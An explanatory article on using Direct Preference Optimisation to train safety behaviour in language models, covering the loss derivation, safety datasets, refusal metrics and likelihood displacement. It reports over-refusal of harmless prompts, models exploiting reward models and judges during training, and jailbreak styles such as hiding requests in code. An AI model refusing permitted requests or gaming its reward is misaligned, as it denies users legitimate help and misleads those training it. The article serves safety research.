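# Direct Preference Optimisation for safety behaviour: stability, over-optimisation and the limits of pairwise safety preferences

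## Preference pairs, Direct Preference Optimisation and safety behaviour

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. These are usually called the chosen response and the rejected response (Liu, Fang and colleagues, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Model builders now use it widely to teach safety behaviour, which means refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and correctly telling the two apart.

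Results have been mixed. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) propose a rival training method and report that open models trained with DPO often refuse harmless requests, lose general quality and remain vulnerable to attack. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some hold that ordinary DPO works well enough if the pairs are well chosen, while others blame its loss function, the quantity that training minimises. A third group thinks a comparison carries too little information about safety, and wants either a separate safety label on every response or an explicit judgement of whether the request is harmful. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, so it may not hold for the largest systems.

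### Demonstrations, comparisons and the two-stage method

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Supervised fine-tuning raises this log-probability for example responses written by people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it as the first stage of training OpenAI's InstructGPT models, with about 13,000 training prompts and a team of about 40 contractors.

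Training on a demonstration of a refusal makes refusing more probable, but the demonstration doesn't show which other responses would be dangerous. A comparison includes a bad response as well as a good one. Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparisons are also often easier to obtain, since people can say which of two answers is better without being able to write a good one.

Before DPO, training on comparisons usually took two stages. Ouyang and colleagues first had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, higher for responses that labellers would prefer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generated a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted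 the language model towards higher scores. From each score the researchers subtracted a penalty that grew as the language model's probabilities moved away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model it had started as.

The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which further training improves the score but worsens the behaviour the score stands for. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic showed this problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained language models against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores, which suggests that the language models were exploiting that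 reward model's errors.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO pursues the same goal as the two-stage method with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952, gives every response *y* to a prompt *x* a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*). The probability that someone prefers response 1 to response 2 is then

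$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts: adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. The model therefore has no zero point, no score above which a response counts as acceptable. For summaries of forum posts this hardly matters. For safety it matters a good deal.

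The next ingredient is the goal of the reinforcement learning stage. Writing π for the language model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the aim is to find the π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses generated by π. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the same responses. Beta sets how heavily moving away from the reference model is penalised.

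This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by −beta turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − *r*/β. Because *r*/β equals the logarithm of exp(*r*/β), it can go inside the other logarithm, next to π_ref. What remains is the divergence between π and a new distribution π\*, plus a term that does not depend on π at all. A divergence is zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best possible model is π\* itself:

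$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(*r*/β), then divides by a constant *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β at 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. The formula is hard to use directly because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every response the model could write.

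Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This expression can now replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same term β log *Z*(*x*), and the subtraction removes it. The probability of a human choice then depends on the language model and the reference model alone. The last step puts the model in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π\* and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With *y_w* for the chosen response and *y_l* for the rejected one, the loss for a single pair is

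$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right]$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The quantity *m* is the margin: beta times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

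Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality. Any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model can take this log-ratio form, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and so affects neither the choices nor the best model. The equivalence with reinforcement learning holds at the optimum, but Cherednichenko and Klypa object that practical training runs rarely converge. They argue that the path training takes, which the gradient governs, matters more than its theoretical endpoint.

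### The gradient, and one pair worked through

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma(-m) (g_w - g_l)$$

where *g_w* is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and *g_l* is the gradient of the rejected response's. Each training update steps against the gradient of the loss, pushing the chosen response up and the rejected response down. The weight σ(−*m*) sets how strong the push is. It is close to 1 when the model ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one, exactly one half at the start of training, and close to 0 once the chosen response leads by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that something like this weight is necessary. When they raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of the others without the weight, a model asked to summarise Reddit posts produced long strings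 of the word "when".

Suppose a prompt asks for help breaking into a neighbour's email account. The chosen response refuses and the rejected response gives instructions. Beta is 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues. At the start, the model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the refusal by 1 nat (the unit of the natural logarithm, here a 2.7-fold rise in probability) and lowers the harmful answer's by 1 nat, the margin becomes 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.598. The table gives other outcomes for the same pair.

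| Change in refusal (nats) | Change in harmful answer (nats) | Margin | Loss | Weight σ(−*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.450 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.450 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.550 |
| +10 | −10 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

The second and third rows have the same loss, although in the third the refusal is less probable than before training. Researchers call this drop likelihood displacement, and it is central to the case against the DPO loss. The last row shows how far a model can move before the push from the loss weakens much. Ten nats is a 22,000-fold change in the probability of a response, but only a tenth of a nat per token if the response is 100 tokens long.

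The original experiments gave good evidence that DPO fits preferences, but they did not test whether the resulting models refuse the right things. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters on film reviews, summaries and single-turn dialogue. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat a human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The dialogue test used Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies, but they asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful.

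### How safety enters a pair

The DPO loss has no term for safety, so anything a model learns about safety during DPO training has to come from the preference pairs. Three public datasets of such pairs recur in the research.

Bai and colleagues built the HH-RLHF dataset by having crowdworkers talk with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and compare two replies at each turn. The crowdworkers compared replies for helpfulness in some conversations and for harmfulness in others. The dataset's base portion has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

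Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the BeaverTails dataset at Peking University. It has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs. It also has 361,903 comparisons, for which annotators ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset from the same university, contains 265,000 question-answer pairs labelled by 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Its 166,800 comparisons come both as separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and as single judgements that trade one off against the other.

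A preference pair can teach a model different things depending on its two responses. The email example above is a mixed pair, with one safe response and one unsafe one, and it teaches the model to refuse such requests if the refusal is the chosen response. In another pair, a user asks how to kill the weeds in a garden, and the chosen response explains how while the rejected response refuses. This pair teaches the model to help. Both responses are harmless, so a safety label, which marks a single response as safe or unsafe, would be "safe" for each, and only the comparison distinguishes them.

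Other pairs compare two refusals, which can only teach a model how to refuse. This is still useful, because Bai and colleagues wanted their models to explain why a request was harmful, and perhaps talk the user out of it, even though a flat "I can't answer that" would already have scored well for harmlessness. Their data gave little guidance on how to do this because it mostly showed models what to avoid. Some of their early models recommended therapy to any user who expressed any displeasure.

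When both responses are harmful, annotators may still pick a winner, and DPO then raises the relative probability of a harmful answer. The winner is at least the milder of the two if annotators rank by harmlessness, but it may well be the more dangerous one if they rank by helpfulness. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. In BeaverTails, a detailed, step-by-step answer counts as helpful, although the exchange as a whole counts as extremely harmful.

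The preferred response in a pair is not necessarily safe, because the Bradley-Terry model has no threshold of acceptability. Adding more comparisons between harmful answers does not create one. Even when a pair contains one safe and one harmful response, the harmful one can be preferred. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user when they collected training data, including for requests that might be harmful, and told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. In BeaverTails, by contrast, Ji and colleagues required the harmlessness ranking to place every harmless response above every harmful one. The same two responses can therefore appear in opposite orders under harmlessness and helpfulness, and a developer who trains on only one ranking teaches the model only that ordering. Audits of the standard datasets are needed to establish how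 often they mark the safe response as preferred.

Harmlessness comparisons sometimes put the more harmful response where the preferred one would normally go. Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke the model and then select the *more* harmful of its two replies, so that the conversation would continue from that reply and expose more weaknesses. In early trials, some workers had been confused by having to provoke harm while picking the less harmful reply, which led to errors in the data. PKU-SafeRLHF has a similar inversion in its notation. In Ji and colleagues' harmlessness formula, the symbol that normally stands for the winning response stands for the more harmful one. Anyone who turns such records into DPO pairs has to reverse them, or DPO will train the model to favour the more harmful responses.

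### Measuring refusals and over-refusals

Evaluations of safety training rely mainly on two measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that obtain an unsafe answer, so lower is better. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses, typically ones that superficially resemble harmful requests. Cherednichenko and Klypa measure attack success on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and other collections of harmful instructions, and over-refusal on XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist of harmless instructions that use alarming words.

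Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the *XSTest* prompts by hand. The test has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten sources of confusion, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about history. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal substances. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts, most of them made by slightly editing a safe one, such as by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The unsafe prompts make it possible to detect a model that scores perfectly on the safe ones because it answers everything.

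Attack success rate and over-refusal rate mean little separately. A model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%. A broken model can also look safe. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained a Llama 3.1 model by DPO with beta at 0.01, its text quality collapsed, and they treated its attack success rate as uninformative. This is why they also scored the helpfulness of replies to ordinary instructions.

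Over-refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. Röttger and colleagues distinguish full refusals from partial ones, where a model objects and then answers anyway, or answers only in part. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is either 38% or nearly 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. The test is also small. Each prompt accounts for 0.4 percentage points, so a two-point gap between training methods is a difference of five prompts. The rate depends on the system prompt as well as on training. When Röttger and colleagues removed the system prompt without changing the model, full refusals fell from 38% to 14%.

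## The case for ordinary DPO on well-chosen pairs

Some researchers keep the DPO loss and try to improve the pairs. DPO is appealing partly because it needs no reward model and, with a fixed dataset, doesn't require the model to generate responses during training. A small team can therefore apply it to a model that someone else has released. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to select pairs for DPO, describes the method as stable and convenient in many settings, but with results that depend heavily on the quality and distribution of the data. If that is right, bad pairs may be the reason a model behaves badly after DPO, and better pairs are the first thing to try.

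Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) made an early, sweeping version of this argument in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*. They trained Falcon 11B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute, on 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with a safer and a less safe response. They scored the answers with Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On ALERT, a benchmark of harmful prompts, DPO raised the share of safe answers from 64.4% to 99.3%. On a version of ALERT with disguised or manipulated prompts, it cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 1.0%. Six of the ten other losses they tried scored higher than DPO on ALERT, but none by more than 0.6 points.

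These benchmarks count only unsafe answers, so they don't measure over-refusal. Falcon also lost general ability, especially in mathematics. Alami and colleagues recommended a different loss, noise contrastive alignment, as the best compromise between safety and performance.

### Comparisons instead of scores

Reinforcement learning usually needs a numerical score for every response. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that such scores are fragile for safety because there is no ground truth to check them against, people disagree about what counts as a violation, and a judge model may use its scale differently from one context to the next. A model in training can exploit the resulting errors. A judge that only picks the better of two answers to the same prompt doesn't need a consistent scale.

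AdvGame trains two language models against each other. An attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to try to make a defender misread it, and the defender writes two answers. A judge model then picks the answer that better steers the user towards safe information on a neighbouring subject if the request is harmful, or the more compliant answer if it is harmless. Both models learn from such choices through the DPO loss. Researchers call this online DPO because the pairs come from the models as they change instead of from a fixed dataset. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the attack success rate on HarmBench's adversarial prompts fell from 31.6% to 4.7%.

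To test the value of comparisons, Paulus and colleagues kept the same loss but had the judge score each answer separately, and marked the higher-scoring one as chosen. Attack success on HarmBench was 14.1% with separate scoring, compared with 4.7% when the judge compared answers. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks (rewordings meant to get a harmful request past a model's refusals), it was 30.8% compared with 8.5%. The rewards logged during training looked better with separate scoring, which fits the idea that the models were exploiting the judge. But those rewards came from different judges in the two runs, so the benchmark results are stronger evidence.

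The experiment supports using comparisons, at least for this judge and this model, and Paulus and colleagues don't claim that the result holds everywhere. It gives less support to ordinary DPO. They argue that a fixed dataset leaves a model vulnerable to attacks missing from that dataset. In their online method, which models generated the training responses mattered even more than the type of judge. Attack success on HarmBench rose to 19.9% when the current models generated the responses instead of a running average of their recent versions. Their judge also knew in advance whether each original request was harmful, which a comparison alone doesn't show.

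Comparisons also did not prevent over-refusal. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with 98.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts before this training and 69.9% after it, although its compliance on XSTest rose from 84.4% to 88.0%.

### A few thousand pairs from the model's own mistakes

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested how far ordinary DPO goes with little data and money. They gathered 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets and labelled them by 27 topics. They rewrote the requests in 18 existing jailbreak styles, such as hiding a request in Python code, and used a language model to add two more, one of which puts the request in the past tense. The resulting dataset, Egida, has 61,830 requests.

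They built a separate set of pairs for each of four models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, which their makers had already trained with DPO. They gave each model the training requests, kept its unsafe answers as the rejected responses, and took safe answers from two unrelated models as the chosen ones. Every pair was therefore meant to be a mixed pair that corrected a mistake the model had made. This produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model.

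The test requests came from topics and attack styles absent from training. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues kept illegal weapons for the test, for example, because models trained on that topic would have had an unfair advantage. Attack success fell by 10% to 30%, and the strongest remaining attack style succeeded about 5% of the time. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily with more data. At cloud prices, even the largest of these training runs would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one. Llama Guard 3 again judged the answers. Its verdicts matched those of human raters 78% of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other, so small differences in attack success mean little.

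The study also shows that good pairs may do much less for one model family than for another. After training on 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the developers' technical reports to explain why Llama responded so much more readily.

Over-refusal varied just as much. On OR-Bench, refusals of harmless prompts stayed fairly stable in three of the models but rose above 20% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama when it trained on nearly 4,000 pairs. That model was also the safest of the four. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then made much larger training sets by adding data from other sources. With 50,000 examples, the small Llama refused up to 35% of the main OR-Bench prompts and 70% of a harder subset, while the large Qwen stayed stable even with 100,000. The Egida pairs did not train the models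 to answer harmless requests, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe data into this kind of training.

### Ordering the pairs by difficulty

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) changed the order in which a model sees its pairs. Their method, Staged-Competence, comes from curriculum learning, which means training on easy examples before hard ones.

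It starts by measuring how difficult each pair is for the particular model. Before any safety training, the model answers the prompt once. A small separate network then turns this answer *ŷ*, the chosen response *y_w* and the rejected response *y_l* into vectors that represent their meaning. The difficulty score is

$$s = \cos(\hat{y}, y_w) - \cos(\hat{y}, y_l)$$

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A high score marks an easy pair, because the model already answers much as the chosen response does. If a prompt asks for malware and the model writes code resembling the rejected response, the score is negative and the pair is hard.

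Kumar and colleagues sort all the pairs from easy to hard and divide them into three equal stages. Within a stage, the pool of pairs available for training grows. After *t* of the stage's *T* steps, the model trains only on the easiest fraction *c*(*t*) of that stage's pairs:

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1 - c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}, \qquad c_0 = 0.01$$

The pool starts at 1% of the stage's pairs and grows to half of them in the first quarter of the steps. The harder half enters over the remaining steps, so the pool grows more slowly as the pairs get harder, which gives the model more time to learn from them.

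At the end of each stage, the trained model becomes the reference model for the next. This returns every margin to zero, so the loss pushes as hard as it did at the start of training. The beta penalty applies only to movement since the previous stage, so the model can end up further from its original state. The method keeps the ordinary DPO loss formula, but it changes more than the order of the data, so supporters of leaving DPO alone can't credit it entirely to better data.

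Kumar and colleagues cleaned two standard datasets, which left 10,931 pairs. They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on about 7,400 of these and held back most of the rest for validation and testing. They compared Staged-Competence with standard DPO and with partial versions of the method, using three random seeds. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that led to a harmful response, averaged over three benchmarks whose prompts differ clearly from the training data.

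| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 84.9 |
| Standard DPO | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| One stage, fixed order from easy to hard | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| One stage, growing pool | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Three stages with reference updates, random order within each | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

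Standard DPO on clean pairs produced most of the reduction in harmful responses, about 61 points. Staged-Competence reduced them by another 13.6 points. Growing the pool of pairs while keeping the reference model fixed achieved about 70% of that further reduction, so the order of the pairs seems to matter more than the reference updates. Across five jailbreak attacks, the average success rate was 20.9% with Staged-Competence, compared with 37.4% with standard DPO.

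The gains came with little harm to the other measures. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2%, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. The method still showed some over-optimisation. Kumar and colleagues cut each stage of Yi's training from five passes over the data to four because the fifth slightly degraded the model's text.

Much of the size of these effects comes from the starting models. All three were "abliterated" versions, from which other developers had removed the built-in safety training. Any refusals must therefore come from the new pairs, which allows a clean comparison of training methods but gives weaker evidence about improving a model that already refuses. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on the original releases, standard DPO left harmful response rates between 0% and 6.7%, and the largest improvement from Staged-Competence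 was 2.9 points. These were single runs, on benchmarks that the models had nearly solved already.

Their test on a larger dataset better supports the case for well-chosen pairs, because having more pairs did not make up for their apparent faults. They built 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, about four times as many as in the cleaned dataset, and trained two of the abliterated models on 36,293 of them. Standard DPO left harmful response rates of 72.2% in Llama and 58.5% in Qwen, far higher than with the smaller dataset. Staged-Competence's better ordering of the pairs reduced the rate to 23.2% in Qwen, but only to 65.6% in Llama. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. The larger dataset also had only 4,617 distinct prompts, with about ten pairs each, so a lack of variety may be part of the reason for the worse results.

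### Selecting a varied subset

If many pairs teach the same thing, a developer could discard most of them. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (*DOG-DPO*, 2026) pooled five safety datasets containing 259,000 pairs and kept 30,000, or 11.6%, for ordinary DPO training. They chose the pairs by estimating the direction in which each would push the model.

The method runs both responses in each pair through the model and averages the model's internal activations over the tokens of each response. It then subtracts the rejected response's average from the chosen response's to get a vector for the pair. Training on pairs with similar vectors should have much the same effect on the model. The method finds the main directions along which these vectors vary in the largest dataset, adds any directions particular to the other datasets, and describes each pair by its strength along each direction.

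The selection itself proceeds one pair at a time. It favours the pair that most increases the determinant of a matrix holding the similarities between all the selected pairs. For two pairs with strengths *q*₁ and *q*₂ and similarity *K*, this determinant is

$$q_1^2 \, q_2^2 \, (1 - K^2)$$

The determinant is zero when the pairs are identical (*K* = 1), however strong they are, and depends almost entirely on their strength when they have nothing in common (*K* close to 0). The method therefore tends to select strong pairs that differ from those it has already picked. It also adds a small bonus for strength.

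On Llama 3.2 3B, the average attack success rate over four benchmarks was 25.4% before training. It fell to 18.9% after training on 30,000 random pairs, 3.4% after training on the selected pairs, and 2.3% after training on all 259,000. On Google's Gemma 3 1B, training on the selected pairs gave a lower rate than training on the full collection (22.8% against 25.6%). Selection and training together took less than a sixth of the time needed to train on everything.

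The pairs had to be varied. When Zhang and colleagues selected them by strength alone, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 10.5% to 25.5%. This seems to conflict with the Egida study, in which adding topics and attack styles helped less than adding pairs. However, the two studies measured variety differently, and pairs about several crimes may still push a model in much the same direction. The benefit of careful selection also depends on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 random pairs already cut the success of an automated attack called AutoDAN from 81.7% to 6.5%, so the selected pairs, which cut it to 0.2%, had much less room for improvement.

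The way pairs are selected also affects over-refusal. One rival method tested by Zhang and colleagues first trains a model with DPO to identify unstable pairs, then removes them. It reduced attack success on the 8-billion-parameter Llama to zero on three benchmarks, but the model refused 39% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. None of the methods that selected pairs without this first step had this problem. The overall "utility" score that Zhang and colleagues report for the smaller models combines tests of truthfulness and toxic language, so it might not reveal over-refusal.

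### DPO in recent open models

Developers of open models still use DPO for safety, usually alongside other training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its model family, gives safety scores after each training stage for the "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. A much longer run of reinforcement learning raised its score to 83.6. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 65.8, 67.7 and 70.7 after the same first three stages.

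DPO thus added only 0.5 and 1.9 points, but the developers had not designed its pairs mainly for safety. Safety datasets supplied 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts, about 6%. For each prompt, the chosen response came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, so that the pairs would differ in reasoning quality. The stronger model's answer to a harmful request isn't necessarily the safer one. The small gains are therefore weak evidence about carefully chosen safety pairs, though they show that a modern model can get most of its safety improvement after DPO.

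Other developers do build pairs specifically for safety. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage with over 100,000 pairs in total. For unsafe requests, the chosen responses are refusals generated by the model itself. For the Japanese model LLM-jp-4, the developers added only one data source specifically for DPO, a set of safety instructions. According to *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), they generated several responses to each prompt and had a judge model score each response's safety from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. They discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not learn to prefer a certain length.

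This procedure brings back the absolute scores that Paulus and colleagues wanted to avoid, but it also adds the threshold that comparisons lack by requiring the chosen response to score above 3. The developers required a gap of only one point between the two responses, so a pair scoring 5 and 4 would pass, and DPO would then train the model against a response that the judge had rated nearly perfect.

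## The case that the DPO loss is at fault

Critics of the DPO loss object that it sets no target for the probability of either response. The loss for a pair depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can improve while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger proportion.

In the earlier example of a request for help breaking into a neighbour's email account, with beta at 0.1, suppose training lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 2 nats and that of the harmful answer by 25. The margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 25) = 2.3, and the loss drops from 0.693 to about 0.096. The harmful answer's probability is now close to zero, but the refusal's probability has also fallen to e^(−2), or 13.5%, of its former value.

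The probabilities of all possible replies sum to 1, so other replies must gain whatever these two lose. If the refusal started at 20%, it ends at 2.7%, and the 17.3 points it loses go to replies outside the pair. Those replies could be harmless rewordings of the refusal, but they could also be nonsense or break-in instructions that differ from the rejected ones, and the loss is 0.096 in every case.

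Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of chosen responses also dropped on a separate test set, so displacement is not limited to the training pairs.

### Why the two responses move together

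A language model does not store a separate probability for each response. The same parameters produce all of them, so an update aimed at one response also moves others. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement and work out when it causes trouble. As before, *g_w* is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and *g_l* is the rejected response's gradient. A small DPO update changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

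$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where *C* is a positive number that combines the step size, beta and the weight σ(−*m*). The inner product ⟨*g_w*, *g_l*⟩ is large when the parameter changes that favour one response also favour the other.

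As long as the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls. But if the squared lengths are 1 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 1.5, both fall, the chosen response by 0.5*C* and the rejected one by 2.5*C*. If the lengths are swapped, both rise, the chosen response by 2.5*C* and the rejected one by 0.5*C*. The margin grows by 2*C* in both cases.

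A joint rise is also a safety problem, because the harmful answer becomes more likely while the loss improves. Yuan and colleagues observed joint rises and joint falls when they trained models on summaries of Reddit posts. The rejected response often had the larger gradient, which favours a joint fall. They also proved, in simplified settings, that the inner product of the two responses' gradients grows as the responses share more tokens.

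A small experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) fits this account. After one update on a single pair of independent responses, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the probability of an unrelated third response barely changed. Responses with a similar meaning also became more likely, and the paper suggests that this may contribute to displacement. DPO thus works as intended on at least some pairs, and problems arise when the two responses are too alike.

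### How preferring "No" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues explain where the lost probability goes, starting with single-token replies. Before generating a token, a language model condenses the prompt into a vector *h*, the hidden embedding. Each token *z* in the vocabulary has its own vector, *W_z*, called its unembedding. The inner product of *h* and *W_z* is the token's score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

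To widen the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens, training moves *h* in the direction *W*_chosen − *W*_rejected. This also changes the score of every other token, by an amount proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

"No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share. The remainder reflects whatever distinguishes the two words, which may have little to do with negation. A token such as "Yes" can match that remainder better than "No" does.

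An invented two-dimensional example shows the effect. The first coordinate stands for negation and the second for how ordinary the word is. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.5, 2), and one step in that direction gives the following results.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 1) | +1.5 | 50% | 29% |
| Never (rejected) | (1.5, −1) | −2.75 | 5% | under 0.1% |
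| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2.5 | 45% | 71% |

The DPO loss improves from 0.693 to 0.503, and the model now mostly answers "Yes". The example leaves out one thing, since real training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes "No" back up. The full theorem includes this and other upward pushes. It shows that the chosen token's log-probability falls faster as the following quantity grows, where the sum runs over all tokens outside the pair:

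$$\langle W_{y_w}, W_{y_l} \rangle + \sum_{z} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

The first term measures how similar the two tokens are. The second is large when the update would boost tokens that already have a high probability under the model.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the chosen token cannot lose probability if *h* stays fixed and only the token vectors change. Displacement therefore depends on how the model represents text as well as on the loss ignoring absolute probabilities, which is why the same loss can be harmless on one pair and damaging on another.

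To test the single-token theory, they trained each model by DPO on one prompt at a time, with beta at 0.1. Each prompt was a question about whether the model would say a given statement. They ran ten prompts for each pair of tokens and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so unstable training does not explain the results. The table gives the largest average fall in the chosen token's probability between any two points in training.

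| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | "No" with a leading space, "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
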